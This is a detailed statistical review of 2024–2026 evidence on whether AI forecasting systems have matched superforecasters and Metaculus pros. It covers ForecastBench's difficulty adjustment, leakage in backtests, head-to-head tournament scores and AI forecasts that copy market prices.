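Long Phan and colleagues based the Center for AI Safety's 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting on 177 past questions. Their bot, FiveThirtyNine, scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd (lower is better). Different outcomes on two questions could have erased this lead of 0.0018. For example, if the bot gave an event a 90% chance and the crowd gave it 80%, changing the outcome from yes to no would move the average gap by about 0.0011 in the crowd's favor.

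The bot also beat the crowd only after the researchers adjusted its forecasts with Platt scaling, which they did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Its original score, 0.0999, was worse than the crowd's. Metaculus notes that the researcher Danny Halawi could not reproduce the result on other questions, and leakage remains a possible explanation. Even if the result held, it would not show that the bot beat the best forecasters, because the comparison was with the general crowd.

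AIA Forecaster has a much stronger claim. On 498 past questions from ForecastBench, it scored 0.1076 against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast (lower is better). If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and their system stayed slightly ahead even with the correction that helped the superforecasters most.

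They also checked for leakage. They estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and found that assuming a forecast of 50% on the most suspicious questions barely changed the score. But the check relied on another language model to spot leaks, and when people reviewed 502 of its decisions, they found it had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. The paper also gives two dates for the end of o3's training data, October 2023 and May 2024. If the later one is right, the data ended less than two months before the questions began, which is shorter than the gap of a few months that Paleka and colleagues advise.

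Part of the system's lead may have come from human forecasts. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.075 when it could see the market price and 0.085 when it could not. If the overall score also relied on those prices, removing them would cut the lead over superforecasters from 0.0034 to about 0.002. Metaculus considers this the most careful of the early parity claims, which seems right. The result made parity plausible in 2025 but could not establish it, because a few undetected leaks could account for such a small lead.

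### Replaying the past without leaks

In 2026 several groups built tests that aim to combine the speed of a backtest with a live contest's protection against leaked answers. These tests let a system search only a stored copy of information available before the answer was known.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small models on 216 Polymarket questions, using an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments saved month by month. Access to the archive lowered the Brier score of eight models, by up to 23%. However, the researchers kept only questions on which they had found strong evidence in the archive, and they rated that evidence partly by whether it supported the real outcome, which made it easier for search to help.

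Search still made forecasts less accurate on some subjects. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the American chart. Most songs don't, so a model without search usually answered correctly. With search, it found fans' enthusiasm and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

Forecast-Dojo has a larger archive of 18.8 million news articles and tests systems on each event at several dates. On 230 events, research tools made all 12 models more accurate, although none was as accurate as the market. Ye and colleagues also let models keep a notebook from one date to the next. This cut the cost of the five commercial models by a median of 24%, but only half of the 12 models became more accurate. A possible weakness is that the archive relies mostly on the dates websites give their articles, which can change after those dates.

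*ForecastGym* avoids that problem by saving search results while the questions are still open. For two weeks from 14 September 2026, its researchers sent queries about 150 prediction-market questions to four commercial search services every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches with filters meant to exclude anything new. The worst service's filtered results practically gave away the answer to 92% of the 60 questions checked. The same model's score improved from 0.224 with results saved before the outcome to 0.080 with those filtered results. A leak of that size could make a mediocre forecaster look far better than any human.

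With the saved results, the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, worse than the market. The choice of search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. But most of that difference came from one poor service, and the model's scores with the other three were within 0.006 of each other. This fits Metaculus's finding that no search provider gave bots a consistent advantage over three seasons.

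*ForecastGym* also examined the cases in which models did much worse than the market. Sometimes the models misread information they had. For example, three models gave a 43% to 60% chance that more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, even though they had information showing that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. But failing to find public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading it. An AI judge made this diagnosis knowing the outcomes, and hindsight makes it easy to see which facts mattered. If the judge was right, better research could make AI forecasts considerably more accurate. But traders had presumably already found many of the missing facts, so finding them would do more to help AI catch up with people than overtake them.

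## AI against superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, describes it as the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, so this conclusion relies on a statistical comparison with AI systems that answered different questions.

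Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the format. Half of the questions are market questions from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling templates with figures from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. One of these asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December 2025.

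Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For each dataset question they give up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. The institute updates the scores every night as questions resolve, and the two types of question count equally towards the overall score. Developers can use any tools on the main leaderboard. A new system appears there only after 50 days, so that enough of its questions have resolved.

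### Comparing people and AI on different questions

Because some rounds are harder than others, the institute corrects each raw Brier score for the difficulty of the question, using a formula given in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*:

adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

If the average difficulty is 0.15, a forecaster who scores 0.20 on hard questions, with a difficulty of 0.25, gets an adjusted score of 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.10. Another who scores 0.10 on easy questions, with a difficulty of 0.08, gets 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.17. Lower is better, so the first forecaster ranks higher despite having the worse raw score.

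A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price implied a 70% chance and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. The institute can therefore compare the superforecasters' margin over the market in 2024 with an AI system's in 2026.

Most dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, adjusting for each forecaster's overall skill. Models that took part in several rounds let the institute compare forecasters across those rounds. For example, if superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a newer model beats the same older model by 0.03 on questions from 2026, the method would rate the newer model and the superforecasters as equal.

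That assumes the older model was equally good in both years. Its knowledge goes out of date, so it may have done worse in the later year, which would make the newer model look better than it is. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data. As a result, comparing 2024 with 2026 requires a chain of several models, and errors can build up from one to the next.

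The market comparison assumes markets are as hard to beat now as in 2024. If traders have become more accurate, perhaps by using AI, the adjustment would understate how good the newest systems are.

The adjustment is still much better than using raw scores. The institute tested it on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

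### How the gap closed

The superforecasters' score comes from a single round in July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. They also recruited 500 members of the public for a one-hour survey. They scored each group's median forecast. If a market question had not yet resolved, they scored the median against the platform's latest crowd forecast.

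The superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121, where lower is better. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even though it had access to market prices. The best model without those prices scored 0.136. The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the models was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The table shows how the overall gap changed over the next two years. The 2024 scores are raw and the later ones are adjusted for difficulty.

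| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (systems from Cassi and xAI) | 0.017 |

The superforecasters' score changes from row to row, although they made no new forecasts, because more of their questions had resolved and the institute recalculates difficulty as it adds questions. For this reason, only the gap between the AI and superforecaster scores is worth following.

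By October 2025 the leading models had overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5's error was still 25% higher than the superforecasters', and much of its score on market questions came from repeating the prices in its prompt. The institute then opened the leaderboard to outside developers. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that systems from xAI and Cassi had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters, a gap it estimated at about a year of AI progress.

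In March the institute changed the scale it uses to report results. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9. A reader later pointed out that the index, unlike the Brier score, is not a strictly proper scoring rule. The institute accepted the correction but explained that it doesn't affect the rankings.

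AI caught up first on dataset questions. A preliminary leaderboard covers only these questions, and systems can appear on it about ten days after they first take part. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. Good Judgment dismissed the episode as noise in a small sample, which was reasonable at the time. But the institute reported that AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by mid-July.

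The superforecasters' lead on market questions disappeared soon afterwards. In April their error was about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. On 29 June a new version of Cassi's system, labelled 10 May, overtook them. That was 50 days after the date on its label, so it seems to have taken the lead as soon as it was eligible to appear.

The superforecasters were still narrowly first overall. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gave their score as 69.3 on the 6 July leaderboard, with several AI systems within their margin of error. Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

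### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

The institute's test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The result fits equal accuracy well, but it also fits a small lead for either side.

The same description also covers weaker results. The p-values for the superforecasters' lead were 0.16 and 0.15 against xAI's entries and 0.14 against Google DeepMind's. Leads like these could easily be luck, but they don't show that the two sides are equal. The superforecasters are still more likely to be the better forecasters.

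More AI forecasts won't remove the uncertainty, because much of it is in the superforecasters' score. Only 57 of the market questions they answered in 2024 had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 count as much toward their overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' error on the 57 questions was 0.0173 lower than the market's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. In October 2025 the institute estimated that AI was improving on market questions by 0.015 a year, so the uncertainty about the superforecasters' true level, an interval about 0.034 wide, equals more than two years of AI progress.

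Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small by comparison. Its error was 0.0220 lower than the market's, which puts it 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters, or one point on the Brier Index (76.6 against 75.6). This is the first time an AI system has ranked above them on these questions, but the institute acknowledges that the result doesn't show the system is more accurate.

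The speed of the change is another reason for caution. On market questions, the best AI went from 0.020 behind the superforecasters in April to about 0.005 ahead, a gain that would have taken more than a year and a half at the earlier rate. Better models and improvements to Cassi's system may well explain most of the gain, but luck has probably helped too.

### When parity was supposed to arrive

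To estimate when AI would catch up, the institute repeatedly fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and extended it to the superforecasters' score.

| Estimate published | Expected parity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, using the Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
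| March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

If parity arrived in July 2026, every central estimate was too late, although July falls within all four intervals. The most recent estimates were the furthest off, probably because the best AI score had barely changed between October and March, which flattened the trend line just before AI improved quickly.

The two March estimates used the same data and differ by two months only because they fit straight lines on different scales, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues said their intervals covered uncertainty about where to draw the line, but not the possibility that progress would stop following a straight line.

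The institute's predictions were more accurate for dataset questions. In both October and January, it expected parity in June 2026, about a month later than it happened. For market questions, its estimate moved from March to August, and Cassi took the lead between those two dates.

In 2024, Karger and colleagues had instead plotted models' scores against the computation used to train them. They estimated that a model would match superforecasters when trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The upper end of their interval was nearly 900 times the lower end, so the estimate was of little use for planning.

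Other people mostly expected it to take longer. According to Bastani and colleagues, the election forecaster Nate Silver had predicted in a podcast that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026 the institute published a survey of its expert panel. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI".

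Those dates were for AI beating the superforecasters, which it has not clearly done overall. But AI matched them within about five months of the survey, so the experts and the public almost certainly underestimated the pace of progress. The superforecasters' own predictions came closest. Many who expected an early date also thought that AI beating the superforecasters would mean little, for reasons that Good Judgment has since developed into a general criticism of the benchmark.

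### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from July 2024. In its reply to the July announcement, it compared ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters had left two years earlier. The institute agrees that comparing AI systems with the 2024 human score becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

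Comparing AI with an old superforecaster score can be fair, because an AI that matches the score has forecast as well as superforecasters did then. But the score's age matters if the statistical link between the two years is biased, or if superforecasters have improved since. They may well have improved, because their AI tools are now much better, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people to use simple ones.

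Dominus checked for one possible bias in the link. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so an unusual mix of prices in the 2024 round could have distorted the superforecasters' score. Correcting for the mix improved their score by only 0.0006. This suggests the bias is small for the market questions, but the check did not cover the chain of models that links the dataset questions.

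A related but stronger complaint is that the superforecasters saw the dataset questions once, under time pressure, while developers have had two years to study the templates and sources and build systems to suit them. The institute planned to update these questions in the autumn as well.

Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. It says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, and that AI should be expected to do well on questions with a long series of data. The institute largely agrees about dataset questions, but replies that AI now also leads on market questions, which often need judgment about unusual events.

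But many market questions look rather like dataset questions. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment had raised this doubt in April, but it still called market questions the category closest to its clients' needs and emphasized the superforecasters' lead on them. Its doubt would be more convincing if it had given it as much weight when the superforecasters were ahead.

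The doubt is still reasonable. Dominus found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the answer nearly certain. Few questions with long deadlines have resolved. A strong score on these questions is therefore only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a war or a close election months ahead, which is what the 2025 prediction was about.

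Another objection is that developers can enter as often as they like. One member of the institute's panel pointed out that with enough attempts, some system will beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Suppose 20 systems were all as accurate as superforecasters, and luck affected each one separately. About ten would rank above the superforecasters, and the best would typically lead by nearly two standard errors, which can look like a real advantage. By August 2026 the institute had tested more than 500 entries, although most were much less accurate than superforecasters.

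The institute's main protection is the 50-day wait. It found that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there, so early rankings are informative but far from final. The institute also warns that results may shift as more questions resolve. Neither the wait nor the warning corrects for picking the best of many entries, so Cassi's narrow lead deserves some scepticism.

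Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, because the superforecasters would have had to be quite unlucky for that many entries to beat them. But the 17 results are not independent. The top three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 are measured against the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every entry benefited.

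Good Judgment's last major objection, that the superforecasters did not work in teams, is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, they moved everyone into a group stage, where participants could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question, and answer questions beyond their original 20.

The study did not use Good Judgment's full method, which involves larger groups, appointed critics and regular updates. Some questions in 2024 had forecasts from only three superforecasters. Neither the institute nor Good Judgment has shown how much the full method would have helped.

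One reader made the opposite complaint in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* on the Effective Altruism Forum: comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters favours the people, because pooling makes forecasts more accurate. That was a good criticism of the 2025 results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models. Because of the advantage of pooling, an AI system can be more accurate than most individual superforecasters while only matching their median forecast.

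Good Judgment adds that AI has not yet matched its superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cited the large leads of Metaculus's Pros over bots, but the Pros' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer 2026 contest (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### The missing rematch

As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published results from the new superforecaster round. If people and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute can compare them directly, without linking scores from different years. Comparing them question by question would also remove much of the noise. In 2024, that kind of comparison was enough to establish a lead of about 0.025 on 200 questions.

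Good Judgment doubts that another round of the same kind would settle much. It would prefer a continuing contest on questions from real decision-makers, with regular updates and more than one format. The institute has planned questions answered with a range of values rather than yes or no, which would meet part of that request.

By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* already treated the matter as settled for ordinary questions. After talking to people at the institute, Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on tests such as ForecastBench. There is better evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them.

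He thinks the open question is how well AI does on other kinds of forecast, particularly conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Models showed early signs of weakness here, doing especially badly on the questions about pairs of events that ForecastBench included at its launch. With those questions included, superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model 0.130, even though Karger and colleagues calculated the human forecasts for the pairs by assuming that the two events were unrelated.

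When the institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Governments often need conditional forecasts because they want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. The institute is preparing an experiment to measure how well AI makes them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

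## AI against professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests in which a team of Pros and a team of bots answer the same live questions. Unlike ForecastBench, these contests compare the two groups directly, without linking scores from different years. The Pros have finished ahead in all six contests with published results, but in 2026 their lead became too small to distinguish from zero.

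### How the contest works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of them, which Metaculus had drawn more or less at random from each week's list. The bot team consisted of the ten bots with the best total scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the team by scores on the shared questions would have favored lucky bots as well as skilled ones.

The Pros had three days for each question and could read and comment on one another's forecasts, so they could catch one another's mistakes. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the Pros had written. A Pro who forecast on the first day and never came back might have missed some late news, but on balance the conditions probably favoured the Pros.

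Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, it took the median. On multiple-choice questions, it took the median for each option and rescaled the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, such as the average price of petrol in April, forecasters gave a probability for every range of values, and Metaculus averaged these distributions.

### Six contests

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

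| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is the one implied by the p-value that Wilson reports for the summer.

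The bots made no clear progress in the first year, though Metaculus titled its report on the second contest *Bots Are Closing The Gap*. It titled its report on the third *Pro Forecasters Crush Bots*. The intervals around the bots' scores were so wide that their true score could have been about −15 throughout.

The bot team gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. This is about four times the standard error of the difference, which is much too large to be luck. Metaculus lists no Pro result for autumn 2025, so it is unclear whether the gap between bots and Pros closed gradually or all at once.

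The summer result doesn't show that the bots improved further. They gained one point, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 78% of the time if nothing had changed. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but its margin of error is nearly twice as wide, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. The published p-values, 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer, make the seasons look more different than they were because the spring test was one-sided. The two-sided p-value for spring is about 0.49.

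Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots a score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. At the top of that range, the bots would typically put about 2% more probability than the Pros on what happened, and at the bottom the Pros would put about 4% more than the bots. Few people would consider either difference meaningful.

### Strong teams from weaker members

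In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot when Metaculus scored everyone individually. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 peer-score points, while the Pros averaged 22.6 and the best of them 25.3. Several members of the bot team were much further behind. The bot team still almost tied with the Pro team, possibly because a team's median forecast can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts that go into it.

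Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Three Pros discuss it and forecast 68%, 70% and 72%. Three bots that can't communicate with one another forecast 50%, 70% and 90%. Compared with a forecast of 70%, the bot at 50% would lose about 8 points on average and the bot at 90% about 15, while the Pros at 68% and 72% would each lose about a tenth of a point. Two of the three bots are therefore clearly worse than any of the Pros, but the teams tie because both medians are 70%.

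The Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each Pro had some of the benefit of pooling before Metaculus combined them, whereas the bots got that benefit only afterwards. GreeneiBot2 and the other bots were in effect competing alone against people who had nine colleagues to consult, so the individual ranking probably overstates the Pros' advantage.

Bots also ranked lower if they missed questions, because the ranking used total rather than average scores. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth, but the interval around that average ran from 11 to 35, so it could have been anywhere from the best forecaster in the contest to one of the weaker bots on the list.

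Individual bots ranked higher by summer. Wilson reports that Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring, though four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. But pooling bots works only if most of them are good. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten.

### Winning most questions by a little

The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split this lopsided would have occurred less than 1% of the time. Metaculus found that the Pros' average lead was still tiny because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For example, if the Pros won their questions by an average of 10 points, the bots must have won theirs by an average of about 14.

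Metaculus doesn't explain this pattern, but it would arise if the Pros were slightly more confident than the bots. Suppose the Pros give an event a 97% chance and the bots give it 95%. The Pros would outscore the bots by 2 points if the event happened and trail them by 51 if it didn't.

Counting wins can therefore be misleading. If one forecaster correctly gives each of a series of events an 80% chance and another gives each 95%, the second will win on four questions out of five but lose by an average of 14 points per question. The average score is the fairer measure, and by that measure the Pros have very little advantage.

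A single surprise can also decide a contest of this size. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* describes a large disagreement in an earlier contest over whether China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would be above 18%. The Pros gave this a 6% chance because they expected the usual seasonal fall, while the bots gave it 62%. The rate was above 18%, and the bots won the question by 234 points.

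Another question was whether any Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of an open tournament in early 2025. The Pros gave this a 0.7% chance because the bots were in 277th and 299th place at the time. The bots gave it 81%, partly because they had failed to find out their own rank. A bot did finish in the top 100, which earned the bots 475 points. Over 99 questions, a win that size adds 4.8 points to the average, enough to turn the Pros' spring lead into a bot lead of about 3.5 points.

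### Results by type of question

The first two contests had only yes-or-no questions. The third, in early 2025, added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead (Wilson and Bash). Metaculus thinks this may partly explain why the gap seemed to widen that year. The table compares the bot team's scores on each question type before and after the improvement.

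| Type of question | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 | Number in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 |
| Numeric, on a continuous scale | −23.2 | 3.5 | 21 |

On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots gained about 12 points rather than 19. That is still a large improvement and a fairer comparison with 2024, when the gap on such questions was about 10 points.

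The bots' lead on numeric questions is less convincing. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples, and the format gives bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can avoid putting any probability on the values in between, while a person has to draw a curve by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes a question's format when it notices bots doing this. The website also rejects numeric forecasts, from bots and people alike, that fall almost entirely outside the permitted range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst mistakes.

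Metaculus sorted these results by question format, not by subject. In spring, the Pros were still slightly ahead on yes-or-no questions. Most questions about wars, elections and treaties take this form, but so do some questions about company filings and sport, which makes the result only a rough measure of the geopolitical forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

### The Metaculus Cup

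Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions that lasts roughly four months. In summer 2025, a bot from the British startup Mantic finished in the top ten. Other entrants had expected the best bot to get 40% of the average score of the top humans, but Mantic's bot got more than 80%. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

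An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the summer 2026 tournament, which ended on 5 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, an amateur in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

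Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple prompt, have been much less successful. Metaculus ranked one of them among people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and it came 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn. In spring 2026, another of its bots, which used a different model, came 33rd of 54. These rankings show no clear trend, and each depends partly on luck.

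Luck can put the worse of two forecasters ahead. In the spring contest between the teams, the head-to-head score typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. If one forecaster were better than another by an average of 2 points a question, with the same variation, the worse forecaster would still finish ahead over fifty questions 22% of the time. Two individuals usually disagree more than two medians do, and if the variation were 30 points, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 32% of the time. Luck matters even more when questions are related, since several may depend on the same war or election.

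The standings changed late in the summer Cup, too. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, published the leaderboard for 20 August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A bot was first with 661 points, and people were second and third with 621 and 588. The bot's lead was 40 points, about what a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance throughout gains on one who gives it 20% if the event happens. Two weeks later the two people were third and fourth, and FutureSearch's bot had risen from outside the top five to fifth.

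Astral Codex Ten concluded from the spring Cup that people and AI were realistically in "a statistical dead heat". That was a sensible guess, but the contest was too noisy to distinguish a tie from a moderate lead for either side. The steady rise of the best bots over several Cups and AI's five places in the top ten in late August are both better evidence than any one win. Those five results aren't entirely independent, though, because many bots rely on the same few language models and will tend to make the same mistakes.

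The Cup tests stamina as well as judgement, because entrants earn the most points by being close to the truth for as long as possible. A bot can update every forecast every day, but most people with jobs can't. The $5,000 prize, shared among all the human entrants, is unlikely to be enough for many of the world's best forecasters to set aside the time. Hindustan Times makes a similar point about who enters, and adds that a four-month contest can't test forecasts about events years away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better at those. He has no obvious commercial reason to say so, but nobody has been able to test his claim because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

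Metaculus (2026) lists the autumn Cup as running until 1 January 2027, so its final result is still to come.

### When a single model might pass the Pros

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a public leaderboard that tracks how well single models forecast with a simple prompt. Each model gets the same instructions and a summary of recent news, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. Metaculus compares each model with other forecasters on questions that both have answered, and sets the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at zero.

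In one snapshot of the leaderboard, the Pros scored 36.0, the Metaculus community 22.4, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, 19.5. In an earlier comparison on 464 Metaculus questions, Lu (2025) found that leading models appeared to beat the crowd but were still significantly worse than experts.

To estimate when a model will pass the Pros, Metaculus plots the best models' scores against their release dates and extends a straight line. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) expected models to pass the community by April and the Pros by mid-2027. In May, it expected them to pass the Pros around June 2027 and described them as still approaching the community's accuracy. The April forecast may still be right, because a model released that month would need months of resolved questions before anyone could score it reliably.

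The gap to the Pros was about 16 points, roughly the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which took OpenAI about 18 months. The estimate assumes that the next 16 points will take about as long. Metaculus calls it a naive extrapolation and warns that progress could speed up or flatten out.

It also assumes that the Pros won't improve, though they can use better AI tools each year. The human scores on the leaderboard are running averages that go back to the first AI forecasts, so a recent improvement by the Pros would raise them only slowly. If the Pros did improve, the line could cross their average before any model was as good as the Pros were at the time.

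That date is for models with little supporting software, however, so it is probably too late for AI in general. Metaculus thinks a good scaffold is equivalent to nine months of progress, which would move the date to September 2026 for the best individual bots. That roughly fits the summer contest, where six of the ten Pros finished behind at least one bot. A team of bots can reach that level earlier, and the spring and summer results suggest that one more or less has.

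## Whether AI forecasters know more than market prices

Anyone can look up a prediction-market price for free, and it is usually a good forecast. An AI system that repeats this price will therefore look like an excellent forecaster, even though users could have gotten the same forecast from the market.

Suppose a market prices many events at 60%. Half of them have an 80% chance of happening and the other half a 40% chance, but traders can't tell which are which. The table compares three AI systems on these events.

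| System | Its forecasts | Expected Brier score | Compared with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 60% every time | 0.24 | Equal |
| Improver | 70% for the likelier half, 50% for the rest | 0.21 | 0.03 better |
| Noise adder | 70% or 50% at random | 0.25 | 0.01 worse |

On an ordinary leaderboard, an AI system that copies market prices would rank above one that adds random noise to them, although neither has any information that traders lack. If a third system made the prices more accurate, and both it and the noisy system moved every price by ten points, their forecasts would look equally independent of the market. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare each system's score with the market prices' score on the same questions.

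### What copying is worth

On ForecastBench's market questions, most entrants are given a price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. In October 2025 the best model on these questions was GPT-4.5, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference across all questions was half a percentage point.

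The reanalysis by Dominus in August 2026 shows how much seeing the market price helps AI forecasters. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, the models scored a median of 51.5 on the Brier Index, where answering 50% every time scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

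Models that aren't shown the market price have been improving quickly, though. Bastani and colleagues estimated that their error on market questions was falling by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 for the best models on the leaderboard that shows prices. Copying the price had already brought those leading models close to the market's accuracy, which hid some of the progress in the models' own judgment.

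The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one explained a forecast by saying that the market's 36% seemed about right. Using a price is sensible when the aim is accuracy, and a forecaster who adopts it after checking the evidence can give the same forecast as one who copies it blindly. Dominus therefore treats closeness to the price only as a resemblance, which doesn't prove how a system works.

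### Who beat the market

Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

The correction matters because, with so many entries, some will look better than the market by luck. At the usual threshold, about 13 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would appear to beat it. Most of the real entries were so much worse than the market that they were unlikely to appear better by luck, but about 90 might have been equal to it. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, did appear to beat the market, which is about as many as chance alone would produce among those 90.

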